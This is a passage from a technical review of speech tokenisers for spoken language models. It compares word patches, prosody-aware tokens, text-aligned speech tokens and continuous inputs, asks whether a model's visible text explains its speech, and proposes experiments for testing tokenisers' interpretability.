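Patches shorten the sequence, so those models could train on about 24% more data for the same computation. Even with equal data, the last version beat the model without patches by 5.3 points on spoken passages and used about 20% less computation, so the extra data isn't the only reason the models with patches did better. In the later conference version of the paper, Lu, Gaur and colleagues (2026) report that the gains increased as the model grew from 420 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

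Word patches look promising for interpretation. In selected groups of words, similarity between patch vectors averaged 0.87 for the same word and 0.43 for different words. The vectors for "sail" and "sailing" were close, as were those for "scissors" and "shears". A researcher might therefore be able to build a dictionary of patch vectors, which isn't possible with individual units. But the recordings came from a speech synthesiser, so the vectors may vary more when real people say the same words.

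The version with the best scores ends its training with patches of four units, which have less readable boundaries because they can start or stop in the middle of a word. The decoder can also use the previous 512 tokens directly, so an explanation based only on patches would miss some of the information that can affect the next unit.

### Keeping intonation but removing the voice

Onda, Futami and colleagues (2026), in *Phonological Tokenizer*, try to keep words and intonation but remove the speaker's voice. They start with 2,000 k-means units from WavLM, then train the encoder and codebook further on 44 hours of transcribed speech. They use a version of k-means that allows errors in later steps to adjust the codebook. The training loss combines errors in transcribing the tokens with errors in rebuilding the audio:

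$$\mathcal{L} = 0.9\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{transcription}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{audio}}.$$

The synthesiser that rebuilds the audio gets a separate vector for the speaker's voice, so the tokens need to carry less information about it. The table shows how well other networks could transcribe speech and recognise emotions and speakers from the tokens, and how often a language model trained on the tokens assigned a higher probability to real words than to non-words.

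| Training loss | Words wrong | Emotion | Speaker | Real words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (WavLM units) | 4.3% | 41.7% | 27.7% | 68.6% |
| Transcription only | 4.0% | 41.7% | 20.6% | 70.0% |
| Audio only | 10.4% | 40.0% | 49.0% | 56.9% |
| Both | 4.6% | 51.7% | 29.5% | 67.0% |

The combined loss made emotion much easier to recognise, with little change in speaker recognition and slightly lower accuracy on words. But on a test of whether the language model preferred speech with a consistent emotion, it scored 67.5% with the new tokens and 80.5% with ordinary WavLM units. So a researcher can't assume that a model uses emotional information just because its tokens contain it.

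The new tokens are still labeled with arbitrary numbers, and there are still 50 per second. Onda and colleagues tested how useful the tokens are for various tasks, but those tests don't show whether each token stands for a single phoneme or stays the same across speakers.

### A speech token for every text token

*Discrete Diffusion for Generative Modeling of Text-Aligned Speech Tokens* (2025) describes TASTE, a method that produces one speech token for each text token in the transcript. Its decoder rebuilds the audio from both, so the speech token doesn't need to encode the words and can represent how the speaker said them. The original method had to average over words because its tokeniser and language model split text differently. *TASTE2* (2026) uses the language model's text vocabulary throughout, so every position has one text token and one matching audio vector.

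This lets a researcher read the word at each position without using forced alignment to find it. But it requires a transcript. In *TASTE-Streaming*, Tseng and Lee (2026) point out that the original method depends on an external speech recogniser, and they build one into the encoder instead.

A recogniser can also supply the wrong label. If it transcribes "Niger" as "Nigeria", a researcher can see the error, which is an improvement over a list of unit numbers. But the speech token for that position might still contain the sound of "Niger", because nothing described here prevents it from repeating information about the word. The model could then answer correctly despite the wrong text, and someone reading only the text would misunderstand why.

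Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, give the language model an ordinary transcript from a speech recogniser, preceded by one vector that represents how the person spoke. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored on average 0.7 points lower on spoken questions than the original text model did on written ones. The gap was 3.1 points for Qwen2.5-Omni. It was 3.6 points when the original text model received the same recogniser's transcripts without the extra vector or further training, so readable input alone doesn't explain the improvement.

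The extra vector, called a prosody embedding, may contain more than prosody. It is an average of hidden states from the middle of Whisper's decoder, where the model computes which words to output. Averaging over the whole question probably hides individual words, but it may not remove them. One test would be to pair the transcript of a factual question with the vector from a different question and see whether the answer changes.

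### Does a model's visible text explain its speech?

Some models, such as Moshi, generate text while they speak, which developers call an "inner monologue". The text usually runs slightly ahead of the speech, so it looks like a readable plan for what the model is about to say.

Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026), in *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models*, measured the effect of this text by training matching models with and without it. The text ran two frames ahead, or 160 milliseconds at Mimi's rate. The models continued three-second spoken prompts, and Whisper transcribed the results. A separate text model then calculated their perplexity,

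$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid \text{prompt}, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\right),$$

where $w_1, \dots, w_T$ are the text tokens of the continuation. A perplexity of 50 means that the text model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 50 equally likely tokens, so lower values suggest more coherent language.

| Model | Perplexity | Difference in phone patterns | Similarity to prompt's voice | Predicted audio quality (1–5) |
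|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech only | 182.1 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 3.19 |
| Speech with text | 52.7 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 3.07 |

The text made the language far more coherent. With only 456 million parameters, the model reached about the same perplexity as a speech-only model with 7.5 billion parameters and much more training data (52.6). But the voice was less consistent, and the predicted audio quality was slightly lower.

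Chou and colleagues measure the phone patterns by comparing the frequencies of five-phone sequences with those in real continuations. They conclude from the small differences across their experiments that speech-only models already learn most local sound patterns. This is plausible, but their phone recogniser also received Whisper's transcript, which may have made odd pronunciations look more normal than they were.

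None of this shows that the visible text determines the speech. At each step, the model predicts both text and speech from the same hidden state. If it outputs "Paris" as text and then as speech, the written word may have led to the spoken one. Or the hidden state may have already made "Paris" likely in both, in which case changing the text might not change the speech.

Chou and colleagues suggest that the model first learns to plan in text, because the perplexity of the text fell earlier in training than that of the speech. But they also point out that the model started from a trained text model, so the perplexity of the text would fall first whether or not the speech depends on the text.

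The model's text sometimes ended while its speech continued, so Chou and colleagues had to make the model more likely to stop speaking. The text can't show what was in the speech after the text ended.

A simple check would be to transcribe the speech and count how many words differ from the model's text. Comparing perplexities isn't enough, since two different sentences can be equally predictable. A stronger test would replace "Paris" with "Rome" in the text just before the model says the word, keeping everything else the same. If the model then says "Rome", the text affects the choice of word. Chou and colleagues didn't run this test. Even if the text passed it, the text would explain only the words, not the voice, pauses or emphasis.

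### The case for continuous inputs

Continuous vectors avoid the information loss of clustering, but they can make it harder for a model to learn language from speech alone. In 2022, Nguyen and colleagues trained models to fill in hidden stretches of speech, using either CPC vectors or 50 units made from them. They measured how often each model gave real words higher scores than made-up ones.

| Input | What the model predicts | Real words |
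|---|---|---|
| Units | Units | 80.0% |
| Vectors from the same layer | Units | 60.2% |
| Vectors from an earlier layer | Units | 77.2% |
| Units | Vectors | 74.2% |
| Vectors from an earlier layer | Vectors | 67.8% |

"Are Discrete Units Necessary for Spoken Language Modeling?" concludes that discrete units are essential for good results. The model needs them as targets but not necessarily as input, since continuous input from an earlier layer worked almost as well. Continuous input from the same layer as the targets seems to have made the task too easy, so the model learned less about words.

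Nguyen and colleagues argue that units help by removing details unrelated to language. In support of this, their classifier identified the speaker correctly 98.0% of the time from the continuous vectors and 34.0% of the time from the 50 units. Without units, a model that has to predict speech may use much of its capacity on the speaker's voice.

A model that only has to answer in text doesn't have this problem. With a small text model, *A Comparative Study of Discrete Speech Tokens for Semantic-Related Tasks* (2024) found that continuous features generally did better than discrete tokens, particularly on tasks that require detailed understanding of meaning. *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features* extended the comparison to tasks such as translation and recognising speaker intent and emotion. Neither type was best for everything, since tokens did better at recognising phonemes.

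Continuous input replaces arbitrarily numbered units with vectors that have no readable labels either, and researchers can no longer tally where each unit occurs.

Units also give a complete record of what the language model receives from the audio. If two recordings produce the same units, the model must give the same probabilities for its answers, even if the voices differ. Continuous vectors from two recordings almost never match, so some difference between them might explain a change in the answer.

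Continuous vectors do have one advantage for experiments, because a researcher can change them gradually and watch how the answer responds.

### Testing explanations directly

Most of the gains above are in accuracy, speed, memory or speech quality. The measurements closest to interpretability are Algayres and colleagues' tests of sound and meaning, Lu and colleagues' comparison of word patches, and the earlier comparison of accent features in four codecs. None of these shows whether researchers can explain a model's answers better with one tokeniser than with another.

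Researchers could test this directly by training the same language model with several tokenisers and then creating errors with known causes. They would create some errors by altering the tokens so that "Niger" became "Nigeria", and others by leaving the tokens intact and editing the relevant fact in the language model. Other researchers, who didn't know which change had been made, would try to identify the cause, and each tokeniser would be scored by how often they succeeded. For tokenisers that include text, the experimenters should also make some of the visible words wrong, to check whether readable labels help researchers find the cause or make them too confident in the wrong one.
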